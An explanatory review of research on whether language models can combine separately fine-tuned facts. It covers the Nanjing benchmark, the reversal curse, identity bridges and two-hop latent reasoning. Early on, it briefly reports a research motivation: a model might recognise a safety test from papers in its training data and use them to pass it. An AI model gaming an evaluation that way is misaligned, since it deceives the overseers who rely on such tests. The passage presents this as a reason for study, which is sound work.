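# Out-of-context knowledge reasoning: can language models combine facts they were fine-tuned on separately?

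## The Nanjing benchmark and its main result

Out-of-context knowledge reasoning (OCKR) is a language model's ability to infer a new fact from several facts it learned in training, when none of them is in the prompt. Suppose a model's training data state in one place that Joe Biden was born in 1942 and in another that Stephen Hawking was born in the same year as Biden, but never give Hawking's birth year directly. A model capable of OCKR could infer that Hawking was born in 1942. *Limited Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the problem with this example. The paper appeared at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing, in November 2024 under the title *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*.

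The five authors, all at Nanjing University, taught open models thousands of invented facts through fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of texts. They then asked questions whose answers follow from two of those facts. The models could repeat the facts but did little better than random guessing on the new questions. When the same facts were in the prompt, the main model scored between 84.7% and 100%.

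### Reasoning without the facts in the prompt

The wider term, out-of-context reasoning, is slightly older. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) defined it as the ability to recall facts learned in training and use them at test time, even though the prompt has no direct connection to them. They were interested in this ability because a model whose training data included papers about a safety test might recognise the test and use information from the papers to pass it.

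Their experiment illustrates the definition. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of fictitious chatbots, including the statements that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. Then they asked, in English, how Latent AI's system would reply to a question about the weather. The prompt mentioned neither Pangolin nor German, so the models had to combine both statements to give the correct reply, which was one in German. Fine-tuning on the descriptions alone failed. The models succeeded only after the researchers added 300 paraphrased descriptions per chatbot, and their success was only partial when they had to combine two statements.

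*Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) is a primer by one of the researchers behind the Pangolin experiment. It defines out-of-context reasoning by where the reasoning occurs and says less about where the facts are. A model reasons out of context when it reaches a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning and that reasoning does not appear in its context window, the text available to it as it answers. Evans gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately answers "Camilo José Cela" has reasoned out of context. If it first writes that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won in 1989, it has reasoned in context, because it can read back the intermediate step. Such written-out steps are called a chain of thought.

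The two definitions differ slightly, and Evans notes that others exist. Evans's definition includes a long sum done without intermediate steps, even though all the numbers are in the prompt. The basic Nanjing experiments satisfy both definitions, since the prompt doesn't contain the facts and the model can't write out intermediate steps.

Real people make poor test cases for this. Hawking's birth year appears in many documents, so a model that gives it correctly has probably memorised it. Evans acknowledges that researchers often cannot be sure whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or memorised it, and uses questions that are unlikely to have been written down. Hu and colleagues were stricter and invented every person and fact.

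### Attributes, relations and three patterns of inference

Hu and colleagues write the problem as a formula:

T₁ ∧ T₂ ∧ … ∧ Tₙ → T̄

Each T on the left is a fact in the training data. T̄ (read "T-bar") is a fact that is absent from the training data but implied by the facts on the left together. If a model trained on T₁ to Tₙ correctly answers a question about T̄, the authors say it has n-ary OCKR ability. They study only the case of two facts, T₁ ∧ T₂ → T̄, which is the smallest in which knowledge about one person can yield knowledge about another. In the opening example, T₁ is Biden's birth year, T₂ is the statement that Hawking was born in the same year, and T̄ is Hawking's birth year.

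The facts come in two kinds. An attribute (A) gives an entity a value, such as a birth year. A relation (R) links two entities, such as being born in the same year. There are six possible ways to combine two facts to infer a third, ignoring the order of the first two, and three of them allow no valid inference. Two people's birth years do not yield a third attribute (A∧A→A). One person's birth year, plus the fact that someone else shares it, yields no new relation between them (A∧R→R). Knowing which people share a birth year does not reveal the year if nobody's is given (R∧R→A).

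The remaining three became the benchmark's tasks. In these examples the names are the authors' own:

| Pattern | Two facts in training | Question at test time | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A∧A→R | BlissfulHarbor was born in 2010. FrostMirage was born in 2010. | Were BlissfulHarbor and FrostMirage born in the same year? | Yes |
| A∧R→A | BlissfulHarbor was born in 2010. XenoGlimmer and BlissfulHarbor were born in the same year. | In what year was XenoGlimmer born? | 2010 |
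| R∧R→R | XenoGlimmer and BlissfulHarbor were born in the same year. BlissfulHarbor and MeadowGlitter were born in the same year. | Were XenoGlimmer and MeadowGlitter born in the same year? | Yes |

The logic is trivial in all three patterns, but they differ in what the model must recall. In A∧A→R, the question names both people, so the model needs to recall their birth years and compare them. In the other two patterns, the answer depends on BlissfulHarbor, whom the question never mentions. The model has to get from XenoGlimmer to BlissfulHarbor on its own before it can use the second fact.

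### The dataset

The resulting collection, ID-OCKR, has seven tasks. Six cover the three patterns, each in a simple and a hard version, and the seventh tests whether a model can transfer facts from English to other languages. Hu and colleagues chose birth years because a model was unlikely to misunderstand them, so wrong answers would more likely reflect trouble combining facts than poor reading comprehension.

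They had GPT-4 invent people with names made from fanciful words, such as "ReverentDawn", that are unlikely to occur in the models' original training data. For each type of fact, they created 420 entities and gave each a random birth year from 1991 to 2010. These years determine the relations. GPT-4 also wrote ten text templates for each attribute and relation. The training data use all ten, and the test questions use one.

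Each training text is a short question with its answer. For example, one question is what year XenoGlimmer was born, and the answer is 2010. Another is whether XenoGlimmer and MeadowGlitter were born in the same year, and the answer is yes. The data also include negative facts, such as that InfiniteBreeze and XenoGlimmer were not born in the same year, so that the correct answer to some test questions is "no".

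The simple versions involve only sameness of birth year. The hard versions add a comparison or a small calculation:

- in A∧A→R, whether one person is older than another;
- in A∧R→A, the birth year of someone who is one year older than a person whose year the model has learned;
- in R∧R→R, whether the first of three people is older than the third, given that the first is older than the second and the second older than the third.

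The paper contains two versions of the last of these tasks. The overview describes a chain of "older than" relations, while the sample data show a chain of generations, in which a parent's parent is a grandparent. It is unclear from the paper which version produced the published score, but both are chains of two relations, so the score is relevant to the same pattern in either case.

The A∧A→R training facts are all birth years, so nothing in them resembles the yes-or-no question asked at test time. The authors therefore added a few examples about unconnected people, which teach the form of the answer without revealing its content. They also controlled the order of names. For a symmetric relation, such as sharing a birth year, the order in the text is random. For other relations, it is the same in training and testing to avoid the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails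 to produce A when asked about B.

### Training the models

Most of the experiments use LLaMA2-13B-Chat, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters (also called weights), the numbers that training adjusts. Full fine-tuning changes all of them, which takes a lot of memory. Hu and colleagues could not fully fine-tune a model this large on their four V100 graphics processors, so they used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A different Hu, with Shen and colleagues at Microsoft, introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021).

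LoRA leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small addition to them. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. For a matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, and the model then computes with

W = W₀ + BA

The rank r is much smaller than d or k. (A factor that scales BA is left out here.) B starts at zero, so the model is initially unchanged, and training adjusts only A and B. The Nanjing team used a rank of 128. At that rank, adapting a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix means training 1.28 million numbers instead of 25 million.

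It seems unlikely that the models failed because LoRA's added matrices were too small to hold the facts. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines found that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and falls behind when the data exceed what the added matrices can store. A few thousand sentences about birth years is a small dataset. Thinking Machines also found LoRA less tolerant of large batches in some settings, and they measured how well models fit instruction and reasoning data, not how well they combine facts. Better evidence comes from the Nanjing paper itself, where two smaller models failed in the same way after full fine-tuning.

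Before testing for inference, Hu and colleagues required that a model answer more than 90% of questions about the trained facts correctly. This rules out the explanation that the model never learned the facts. At 90% recall for each fact, a model would have both facts about 81% of the time. If it combined them without error, it should score around 81% on the birth-year questions and, with guesses for the rest, around 90% on the yes-or-no questions. However, the training texts state relations as yes-or-no questions that name both people, so for relations the 90% measures whether the model could confirm a pair it was given, not whether it could name XenoGlimmer's partner unprompted.

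### Scores at chance level

The experiments compared three conditions. In separate training, the two facts needed for an answer appear in different training examples. In adjacent training, they appear next to each other in the same example. For instance, an example might state that EclipseQuiver and XenoGlimmer were born in the same year, then that MeadowGlitter and XenoGlimmer were too. No example states the conclusion that EclipseQuiver and MeadowGlitter share a birth year. In the in-context condition, the facts are in the prompt.

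The yardstick is chance level, the score of random guessing. For a yes-or-no question that is 50%. For a birth year, with 20 possible values and credit only for an exact match, it is 5%. LLaMA2-13B-Chat scored as follows, in per cent:

| Task | Chance | Separate | Adjacent | In-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A∧A→R, simple | 50.0 | 50.8 | 51.8 | 100.0 |
| A∧R→A, simple | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 100.0 |
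| R∧R→R, simple | 50.0 | 50.5 | 52.5 | 89.3 |
| A∧A→R, hard | 50.0 | 50.8 | 52.6 | 84.7 |
| A∧R→A, hard | 5.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 100.0 |
| R∧R→R, hard | 50.0 | 52.3 | 51.5 | 86.5 |

After training, every score is within three points of chance. The simple A∧R→A task is the Biden and Hawking case with invented names. After training on the two facts separately, the model named the right year 5% of the time, the same rate as guessing. With both facts in the prompt, it was right every time.

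The in-context scores show that the model understands what it means to share a birth year and can draw the conclusion. The authors attribute most of its remaining errors to format or misunderstanding. Their overview of the hard A∧R→A task mistakenly gives the birth year of a person one year older as "year + 1", when it should be a year less. The answer key is very unlikely to contain the same mistake, because the in-context score on this task is 100%.

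A model could in principle draw the conclusion during training, storing it in its weights along with the original facts, or later, when asked the question. Adjacent training puts the two facts side by side, which should help the model draw the conclusion during training if the only obstacle is that the facts otherwise never appear together. Adjacent scores were higher than separate scores in five of the six tasks, but by two points or less. Hu and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty generating new knowledge during training. They then tested whether practice in reasoning, or help with retrieving the facts, would change the results when the model answers questions.

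### Other models, and how much is noise

The team repeated the separate and adjacent experiments on four more models. Baichuan2-13B-Chat and Pythia-12B, a model without chat training, learned the facts through LoRA. LLaMA2-7B-Chat and LLaMA3-8B-Instruct were small enough for full fine-tuning. This table gives the lowest and highest score for each, in per cent, across both conditions:

| Model | Fine-tuning | Yes-or-no tasks (chance 50) | Birth-year tasks (chance 5) |
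|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-13B-Chat | LoRA | 50.0–54.7 | 4.5–7.5 |
| Pythia-12B | LoRA | 50.5–59.7 | 5.5–7.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | full | 49.0–54.5 | 5.5–6.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | full | 49.3–53.5 | 3.5–8.0 |

Whether a score of 54% means anything depends on how many questions the test contains. Neither the paper nor the description of the code repository that the group, NJUNLP, published with the test data gives the test-set sizes, but the scores allow an estimate. Most yes-or-no scores are multiples of 0.25 percentage points, which implies about 400 questions, and the birth-year scores are multiples of 0.5 points, which implies about 200. Most scores on the hard A∧A→R task fit a total of 380 questions.

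Given those numbers, a model guessing at random would, 95 times in 100, score between about 45 and 55% on a yes-or-no task and between about 2 and 8% on a birth-year task. All the main model's scores in the separate and adjacent columns are well inside these ranges. Nearly all the other four models' scores are too, with LLaMA3's 8.0% right at the edge.

The scores tend to be slightly above chance, which may be due to how the results were selected. Hu and colleagues trained at three learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights) and kept the "optimal result". They do not specify whether that means the best test score. If so, this selection alone would raise a guessing model's score by about two percentage points on a yes-or-no task and by a little over one on a birth-year task. The main model's eight yes-or-no scores average 51.6%, and the twenty birth-year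 scores from all five models average 6.0%, so selection could explain most of the excess over chance.

Pythia-12B is the exception on the hard A∧A→R task, which asks who is older. It scored 56.8% after separate training and 59.7% after adjacent training. The second figure is the furthest from chance of the sixty scores that the five models got on these six tasks after separate or adjacent training. It is nearly four standard errors above 50%, which is too far to be luck even among sixty scores. None of the five models scored below 50% on this task after either kind of training, and their ten scores average 53.8%, compared with 50.9% on the simple version.

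Pythia's small advantage on the hard task is weak evidence that it combined two facts, because a model can beat chance on that task by recalling just one of the two birth years. For example, nobody in the dataset is older than a person born in 1991 or younger than a person born in 2010. This doesn't help on the simple version, where knowing one person's birth year barely helps predict whether a second person shares it. Recalling a single fact would therefore produce the pattern Pythia showed, with a small advantage on the hard task and almost none on the simple one.

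The finding is less certain for models other than these five. None of the five has more than 13 billion parameters, which the authors attribute to limited computing resources, and they could not assess models such as GPT-4. They also taught the facts only through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. They did not study later stages such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model according to people's judgements of its replies. They used ten wordings per fact, compared with 300 paraphrases in the Pangolin experiment, so more varied training texts might have helped.

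In the body of the paper, the authors call the failure a common weakness of models of this size, and their results support this. In an appendix, they make the stronger claim that current models have inherent limitations. Results from five models released in 2023 and 2024 are not enough to support that claim, and Evans describes Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 tests of newer models as a notable update on the earlier work.

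## Why the models failed: retrieval and the reversal curse

Hu and colleagues considered two explanations for the chance-level scores. The model might be unable to draw a conclusion from two learned facts, or it might fail to recall the facts when needed. They trained LLaMA2-13B-Chat on each skill separately, using the three simple tasks. Training in reasoning raised the scores slightly. After training in retrieval, the model solved one task but stayed near chance on the other two.

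### Practice in reasoning

The basic training data contained no worked inferences, so the researchers added some. They trained the model on two facts and the conclusion for some people in the data, and on only the two facts for others. The test questions were about the second group. The researchers used 10,000 training examples, which is a lot for inferences this simple.

The model then scored 56% on A∧A→R, 7.5% on A∧R→A and 59.5% on R∧R→R. The authors call this a slight improvement and conclude that better reasoning alone is not enough.

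The improvement is probably real, though. NJUNLP's published repository has one set of test data for this experiment and the basic ones, so the yes-or-no tests probably again had about 400 questions. On a test of that size, 59.5% is nearly four standard errors above chance. But a model that reliably recalled and combined the facts would score around 90%, so even on this task the practice closed less than a quarter of the gap.

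### Writing the facts out first

In the other attempt, the authors used a chain of thought. They fine-tuned the model to write down the facts it needed before answering, following a fixed template for each task, and put the test questions in the same template. For A∧A→R, they prompted the model to go through the birth years of the two people in the question. For the other two tasks, they prompted it to work from the birth year of someone else born in the same year as XenoGlimmer, but didn't name that person. A correct response would first state that XenoGlimmer and BlissfulHarbor were born in the same year, then give the second fact and the conclusion.

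The authors scored the final answers and also counted how often the model had written both facts correctly. All figures are percentages:

| Task (simple version) | Chance | After reasoning practice | After retrieval practice | Both facts retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A∧A→R | 50.0 | 56.0 | 93.5 | 89.8 |
| A∧R→A | 5.0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| R∧R→R | 50.0 | 59.5 | 52.0 | 0.0 |

The 93.5% is close to what we would expect from the retrieval rate. A model that always answers correctly when it has both birth years right, and guesses otherwise, would score 0.898 + 0.102 × 0.5 ≈ 0.95. So the model had little trouble comparing the two years once it had written them down.

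Hu and colleagues infer that the model can retrieve attributes when told to but cannot retrieve relations, and that retrieval is the main bottleneck in OCKR. They point out that the model can confirm that two people share a birth year yet be unable to name one when given the other. They call this difficulty analogous to the reversal curse.

Retrieval is a less natural explanation for the A∧A→R scores. The model could state the birth years when asked, but it scored only 56% when it had to answer immediately, even after practice in reasoning. It had trouble recalling two years and comparing them without writing anything down. Only the other failure, in which the model could not produce a partner's name at all, resembles the reversal curse.

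### What the reversal curse is

A model can learn what Valentina Tereshkova did from the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" and still be unable to say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* and demonstrated it with invented celebrities. Several of these researchers had also worked on the Pangolin experiment.

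They fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about these celebrities. Some statements put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases, all in the same order. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, gave these percentages of correct answers:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
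|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |

The 50% is partly a matter of scoring, since a model is less likely to reproduce a whole description exactly than a name.

A model could score near zero and still have learned something, if training had made the right name more likely but not the most likely answer. The researchers checked this for the facts that put the name first, and found that, given a description, the models assigned the right name no more probability than a random name from the training data. Using larger datasets, trying other model families, and adding celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders didn't help. But models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt. The Nanjing experiments show the same contrast between facts in the prompt and facts in the weights.

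Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a parent for 79% of them, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time. The researchers treat this as weaker evidence because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data.

The usual explanation is that these models learn to predict text from left to right. A model trained on "A is B" learns to predict B from A. The reverse question requires it to predict A from B, which that sentence doesn't train it to do. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, describe a 2024 proof by Zhu and colleagues for a simplified one-layer model. In that model, training brings the probability of the forward answer close to one, while the probability of the reverse answer never rises above chance.

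### Does the curse explain the zeros?

The Nanjing team did not train a relation in one order and test it in the other. They also randomised the order of names for the shared-birth-year relation, where both 0% retrieval scores occurred.

This makes the curse a poor explanation for those scores. In the paper's sample training text, the question puts XenoGlimmer before MeadowGlitter and the answer reverses them, so a single example contains both orders. Even if each pair had appeared in only one order, about half the pairs would have been in the order the test needed. If order were the only obstacle, the model should therefore have named the partner in about half the cases, but it got none right.

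The yes-or-no format of the relation texts may also have contributed to the failure. When the model learns to answer whether MeadowGlitter and XenoGlimmer were born in the same year, both names are in the question, so it only has to choose yes or no and never has to recall one name from the other. Birth years appear as open questions, so the model has to produce "2010" from a name alone. The comparison between 89.8% and 0% is confounded because the model also learned attributes and relations in different formats.

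Fine-tuning on questions and answers usually trains a model to produce only the answers. If the Nanjing team also trained the model on the questions, it would have had some practice in predicting the second name from the first. But that practice would have helped little, because the questions whose answer is "no" also pair names.

Shared birth years are a further difficulty. Each person in this dataset has about 20 others born in the same year, whereas each of Berglund and colleagues' descriptions fitted one person. The model may have had several partners to choose from, and the authors do not explain whether they accepted any of them or only a particular one. Strict scoring can't have hidden many successes, though. If the model had named anyone born in the right year and recalled that year, it would have got the final answer right, but its final answers on A∧R→A were right only 7.5% of the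 time.

The objection about yes-or-no questions is based on the paper's published examples. The repository includes the training data for the retrieval experiment, so other researchers can check whether the rest of the texts use the same format. They could also test the objection directly by giving each invented person one twin and teaching the pairs through open questions, such as who XenoGlimmer's twin is. If the model could then name the twin in the trained direction but not in reverse, that would be the reversal curse. If it could name the twin and also infer birth years, the original question format probably caused the failure.

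### Recognising a name and recalling it

*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives further evidence that models can confirm a link they cannot produce. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned six chat models on Berglund and colleagues' celebrities and tested them with open and multiple-choice questions. One was LLaMA2-13B-Chat, the main model in the Nanjing experiments. After learning facts with the name first, it scored 2.2% on open questions asking for the name that went with a description, based on how many of the correct words its answers contained. When the question listed four names, it picked the right one 70.3% of the time.

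The pattern was the opposite for facts that put the description first. The model scored 91.0% when asked for the name outright, but chose correctly from four names only 27.8% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards starting from names. When told to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the model wrote one with a name as its subject at least 89% of the time. Starting from a name works only if the model learned the fact with the name first.

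*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the gap persists in much stronger models. The study took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, about each fact in the order of the source text and in reverse. To separate failures of recall from missing knowledge, it looked at facts that a model could supply when given the original passage up to where the fact appears. Without a chain of thought, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these facts in the direct order and 74% in reverse. All but one of the models did worse in reverse. When GPT-5 could reason first, its gap fell from nine percentage points to two.

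These gaps are far smaller than GPT-3's near-total failure, but the two tests are not equivalent. Berglund and colleagues controlled the order of every test fact, whereas a fact on Wikipedia may appear in the opposite order elsewhere in a model's training data. The results show that the curse has a relatively small effect on strong models for facts from Wikipedia, but not that these models can learn to reverse a fact from text that states it in only one direction.

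On multiple-choice questions, Calderon and colleagues found that the reverse direction was no harder than the direct one. They conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and that the curse is a failure of recall. That seems too strong, because a model given four names can start from each one, recall what it learned about that person and compare it with the description. This uses only the trained direction, and it fits Lin and colleagues' finding that models fail multiple-choice questions when they can't start from names. A chain of thought may also help by letting a model propose a name and then check it. The model had little chance to do this with the Nanjing template, because it had to name XenoGlimmer's partner in its first sentence.

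### What the model has to predict in training

If left-to-right prediction causes the curse, other kinds of training should reduce it. One alternative is masking, in which researchers blank out parts of a text and train the model to fill them in. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared masking with ordinary training on four sets of invented facts. Many facts appeared in both directions, to teach the models that the relations were reversible, but each test fact appeared in only one direction. When tested in the other direction, models given ordinary training had near-zero accuracy. On the celebrity facts, BERT-Large, a model built for masking, reached 86.4%. Gemma-3 4B, a left-to-right model that saw a masked copy of each text before the full one, reached 45.0%.

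The researchers then repeated the training without ever masking the source entity, the A in "A is B". On all three datasets where they report this test, reverse accuracy fell to 0%. A model could recall A from B only if its training had required it to predict A. This supports the objection to the Nanjing format. Yes-or-no questions that already contain both names don't require the model to predict either name from the other, so one would expect 0% retrieval whatever the order of the names.

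Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity for a fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and a linear classifier could not reliably distinguish such pairs from some other pairs of facts. They conclude that the models seem to store the two directions separately, though they do not rule out a nonlinear link.

The theory that Jeon and colleagues developed fits this picture. They study masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks in any order and suffer less from the curse. Filling the blank in "___ is B" trains a model to recover A from a B on its right, but the reverse question, "B is ___", puts B on the left. In their one-layer model, B adds

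α × Y(A,B)

to the score for A. Y(A,B) measures how strongly B counts as evidence for A, wherever the two stand, and α is how much attention the model pays to B from the blank. Training on the first sentence raises Y(A,B), and the reverse question uses the same number. The strength of the link from A to B is a separate number, Y(B,A). So a model can cope with a change in word order, provided that it has learned to predict A from B.

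### The identity bridge

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, got a left-to-right model to reverse facts by adding sentences to its training data that seem to carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". They did not change the training method or add any reversed facts. They call the added sentences an identity bridge, a device that other researchers had proposed for two-hop questions.

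Their proof concerns a one-layer model with fixed attention, which stores what it learns in a single matrix. Each column stands for a name in the question and each row for a possible answer. Many matrices fit the training facts equally well, but gradient descent tends towards those with a small nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. This favours matrices whose columns repeat one another.

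One couple is enough to show the idea in simplified form. Suppose training on "Alice's husband is Bob" sets the link from Alice to Bob at 1, and let x be the link from Bob to Alice, which no training sentence determines. With the identity sentences, each name is also linked to itself:

| | Alice in the question | Bob in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "Alice" | 1 | x |
| Answer "Bob" | 1 | 1 |

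Without the identity sentences, the links from Alice to Alice and from Bob to Bob can stay at 0. The nuclear norm is then 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x = 0, so the model learns nothing about Bob's wife. With the identity sentences, those links are 1, and the nuclear norm for x up to 1 is √(4 + (1 − x)²). The norm falls until x = 1 and rises after that, so the preferred matrix contains the reversed fact.

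Ma and colleagues prove the general result for two or more couples, using margins between right and wrong answers instead of fixed entries. They assume the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", which idealises what a real model learns.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, on 100 randomly matched couples. When the training data included the simple sentence "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned the reversals and often answered that Bob's wife was Bob. After they reworded the sentence as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated each forward fact six times, it answered about 50% of the reverse questions correctly, compared with almost none after training on the forward facts alone.

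Accuracy was close to 100% when the names were numbers that the model reads as one token (a unit of text), but only about 10% when the names were three tokens long. It also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's weights small during training.

With the reworded sentences, the model learns that the name of Alice's husband is Bob and, in a separate example, that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice. No training sentence states who Bob's wife is, so the model has to combine the two facts to answer. Ma and colleagues prove that, in their one-layer model, reversal with an identity bridge is equivalent to a problem in out-of-context reasoning. In their experiment, a small model therefore combined separately trained facts about half the time, with training data designed to help it do so.

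## Other experiments on combining two learned facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) gave larger models hundreds of solved examples, which is more direct help than an identity bridge. They asked two-hop questions, which need two facts in sequence. To say in which city Russ's spouse was born, a model has to recall that Russ is married to Hay and then that Hay was born in Showing. Hay is the bridge entity, which connects the two facts but isn't named in the question. The A∧R→A questions in the Nanjing benchmark have the same structure, but they ask for a birth year instead of a city, and the bridge entity is someone born in the same year instead of a spouse.

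### Solved examples, but no transfer

The researchers invented 693 such chains of person, spouse and city. For 450 chains, the training data contained both facts and the two-hop question, answered directly in some examples and with a chain of thought in others. For the other 243, it contained only the two facts, in separate examples, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. With 30 wordings of each question, there were 68,580 training examples.

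They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four models learned the single facts and answered the new two-hop questions well when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was at chance level, which is close to zero when the answer could be any of many cities. GPT-4o's failure matters because Hu and colleagues could not test a model of that class.

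Balesni and colleagues also looked at the loss, which is higher when a model gives the right answer a lower probability. For Llama and Qwen, the loss on the correct cities was nearly identical to the loss on randomly shuffled ones throughout training, so training on the 450 solved chains did not help the models with the other 243.

Two attempts to fix this from inside the model also failed. These models are transformers, which process text through layers in a fixed order, so they have to find Hay in an earlier layer than the one where they look up Hay's birthplace. The researchers trained the marriages into the first 12 or so of Llama's 32 layers and the birthplaces into the next 12, but accuracy stayed at chance. They had doubted that layer order was the whole problem, since facts stored in random layers would be in the right order about half the time. They then rewarded the model for representing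 Hay internally as it read "Russ's spouse". It learned to do this for the solved chains but not for the test chains.

### Shared documents and real facts

Balesni and colleagues found that Llama did better when both facts about a couple appeared in the same training document. Its accuracy was above zero, and it held up when details about the couple's heights and hobbies separated the two facts. Adding facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and adding facts about ten reduced it to chance, although the loss was still lower than for random answers.

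They suspect that the model learned a direct link from Russ to Showing because both names appear in one text. If so, it drew the connection during training, as the adjacent condition in Nanjing was meant to encourage, and didn't combine two facts when asked.

The clearest success came from combining invented facts with real ones. The researchers taught Llama facts linking fictional people to real things, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. Then they asked about the real thing without naming it, such as who created her favourite language. Across 17 small sets of facts, the model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It immediately answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, without having seen any solved two-hop examples. Memorisation can't explain the 20%, because no text before the experiment connected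 these people with the answers.

### Why the Nanjing models did worse

The two teams got different results in two places. Adjacent facts helped Llama but made almost no difference in Nanjing, and written-out steps worked for spouses but not for shared birth years. Their designs differ in several ways that could matter:

| | Hu and colleagues | Balesni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How training presents the link | Yes-or-no question naming both people | Open question, such as who Russ is married to |
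| Possible partners for each person | Can be more than one | One |
| Order of the two people | Random for shared birth years | Same in training and testing |
| Names | Invented compounds, such as XenoGlimmer | Single tokens for Llama 3 |
| Wordings per fact | 10 | 30 |
| Solved examples in the adjacent condition | None | 450 chains |

The yes-or-no format could explain why adjacent facts did not help with R∧R→R. After seeing EclipseQuiver and MeadowGlitter in one example, the model may learn to associate them, but the association alone doesn't show that the answer is yes, because other examples pair names in statements that their years differ.

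The format is a weaker explanation for A∧R→A. If the team built those adjacent examples in the same way, each contained both XenoGlimmer's name and the year 2010, which a direct link would need. The score still rose only from 5% to 6%. The lack of solved examples is a more plausible cause, and so is the order of the facts, since Balesni and colleagues always put the marriage before the birthplace.

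The models' written-out steps probably differed because Llama had practised producing "Hay" from a question about Russ, while the Nanjing model had practised only saying yes or no. Llama's task must also have been easier because it had only one spouse to recall, in a fixed order and with a one-token name. No experiment has changed these features one at a time, so we can only guess how much each contributes. Solved examples can't explain the difference, because both teams trained on them. Llama became much worse at step-by-step answers when Balesni and colleagues removed these examples, but the Nanjing model never named the right partner even with them.

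### Relations between invented symbols

The experiment closest to the Nanjing relation tasks also used a yes-or-no format. In *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) added new tokens to the vocabularies of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and taught the models how the tokens were related. Training changed only the new tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside the model.

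The experiments used three relations: equality, "smaller than" and "is a proper subset of". Equality is like sharing a birth year, and "smaller than" is like being older. Llama was trained on the links between neighbouring tokens in a chain, then tested on tokens further apart. When the training data for "smaller than" contained only these links, every correct answer was yes, and Llama learned to answer yes to almost every question. It scored 97% or more on the longer links but 1% when asked whether the relation held in reverse.

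The researchers therefore added further examples, including some whose answer was no. These are Llama's scores on the longer links, in per cent, with chance at 50:

| Relation | Learned, two links apart | Learned, furthest apart | In the prompt, two links apart | In the prompt, furthest apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 57 | 45 (four links) | 60 | 45 |
| Smaller than | 61 | 90 (nine links) | 39 | 37 |
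| Proper subset | 66 | 68 (four links) | 50 | 50 |

The 57% for equality is a little above the 50.5% that LLaMA2-13B scored on the matching Nanjing task. The results for "smaller than" look stronger but are harder to interpret. The added examples include statements that later tokens in the chain are not smaller than earlier ones, so the model could have answered some questions by reversing a single fact.

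For "smaller than", tokens further apart in the chain were easier for Llama to compare. They should have been harder if it were working through the chain link by link. Averaged over ten training runs, the embeddings for "smaller than" lay along a curve in the right order, much as Llama's embeddings for ordinary numbers do, and those for equality formed separate groups. Shaki and colleagues draw no conclusion about when the inference happens, but this arrangement suggests that much of it happens during training, when each example moves two tokens into place, so that the model later only has to compare their positions. However, the pattern is visible only in the average, not in any single run.

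Shaki and colleagues also report that the models learned that equality works in both directions, and they attribute the reversal curse to the ambiguity of the word "is". But their questions always contain both tokens, so they don't test whether a model can produce one when given only the other.

### Facts in the prompt are not always easy

In these experiments, putting the facts in the prompt often worked no better than training on them, which is the opposite of the Nanjing result. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with a task very close to A∧R→A. The model reads three people's birth years and the name of someone born in the same year as each of them, then has to give the birth year of one of these other people. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%. The study tested models with up to 8 billion parameters and one trillion tokens of training. Only the largest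 transformers beat guessing, scoring about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first.

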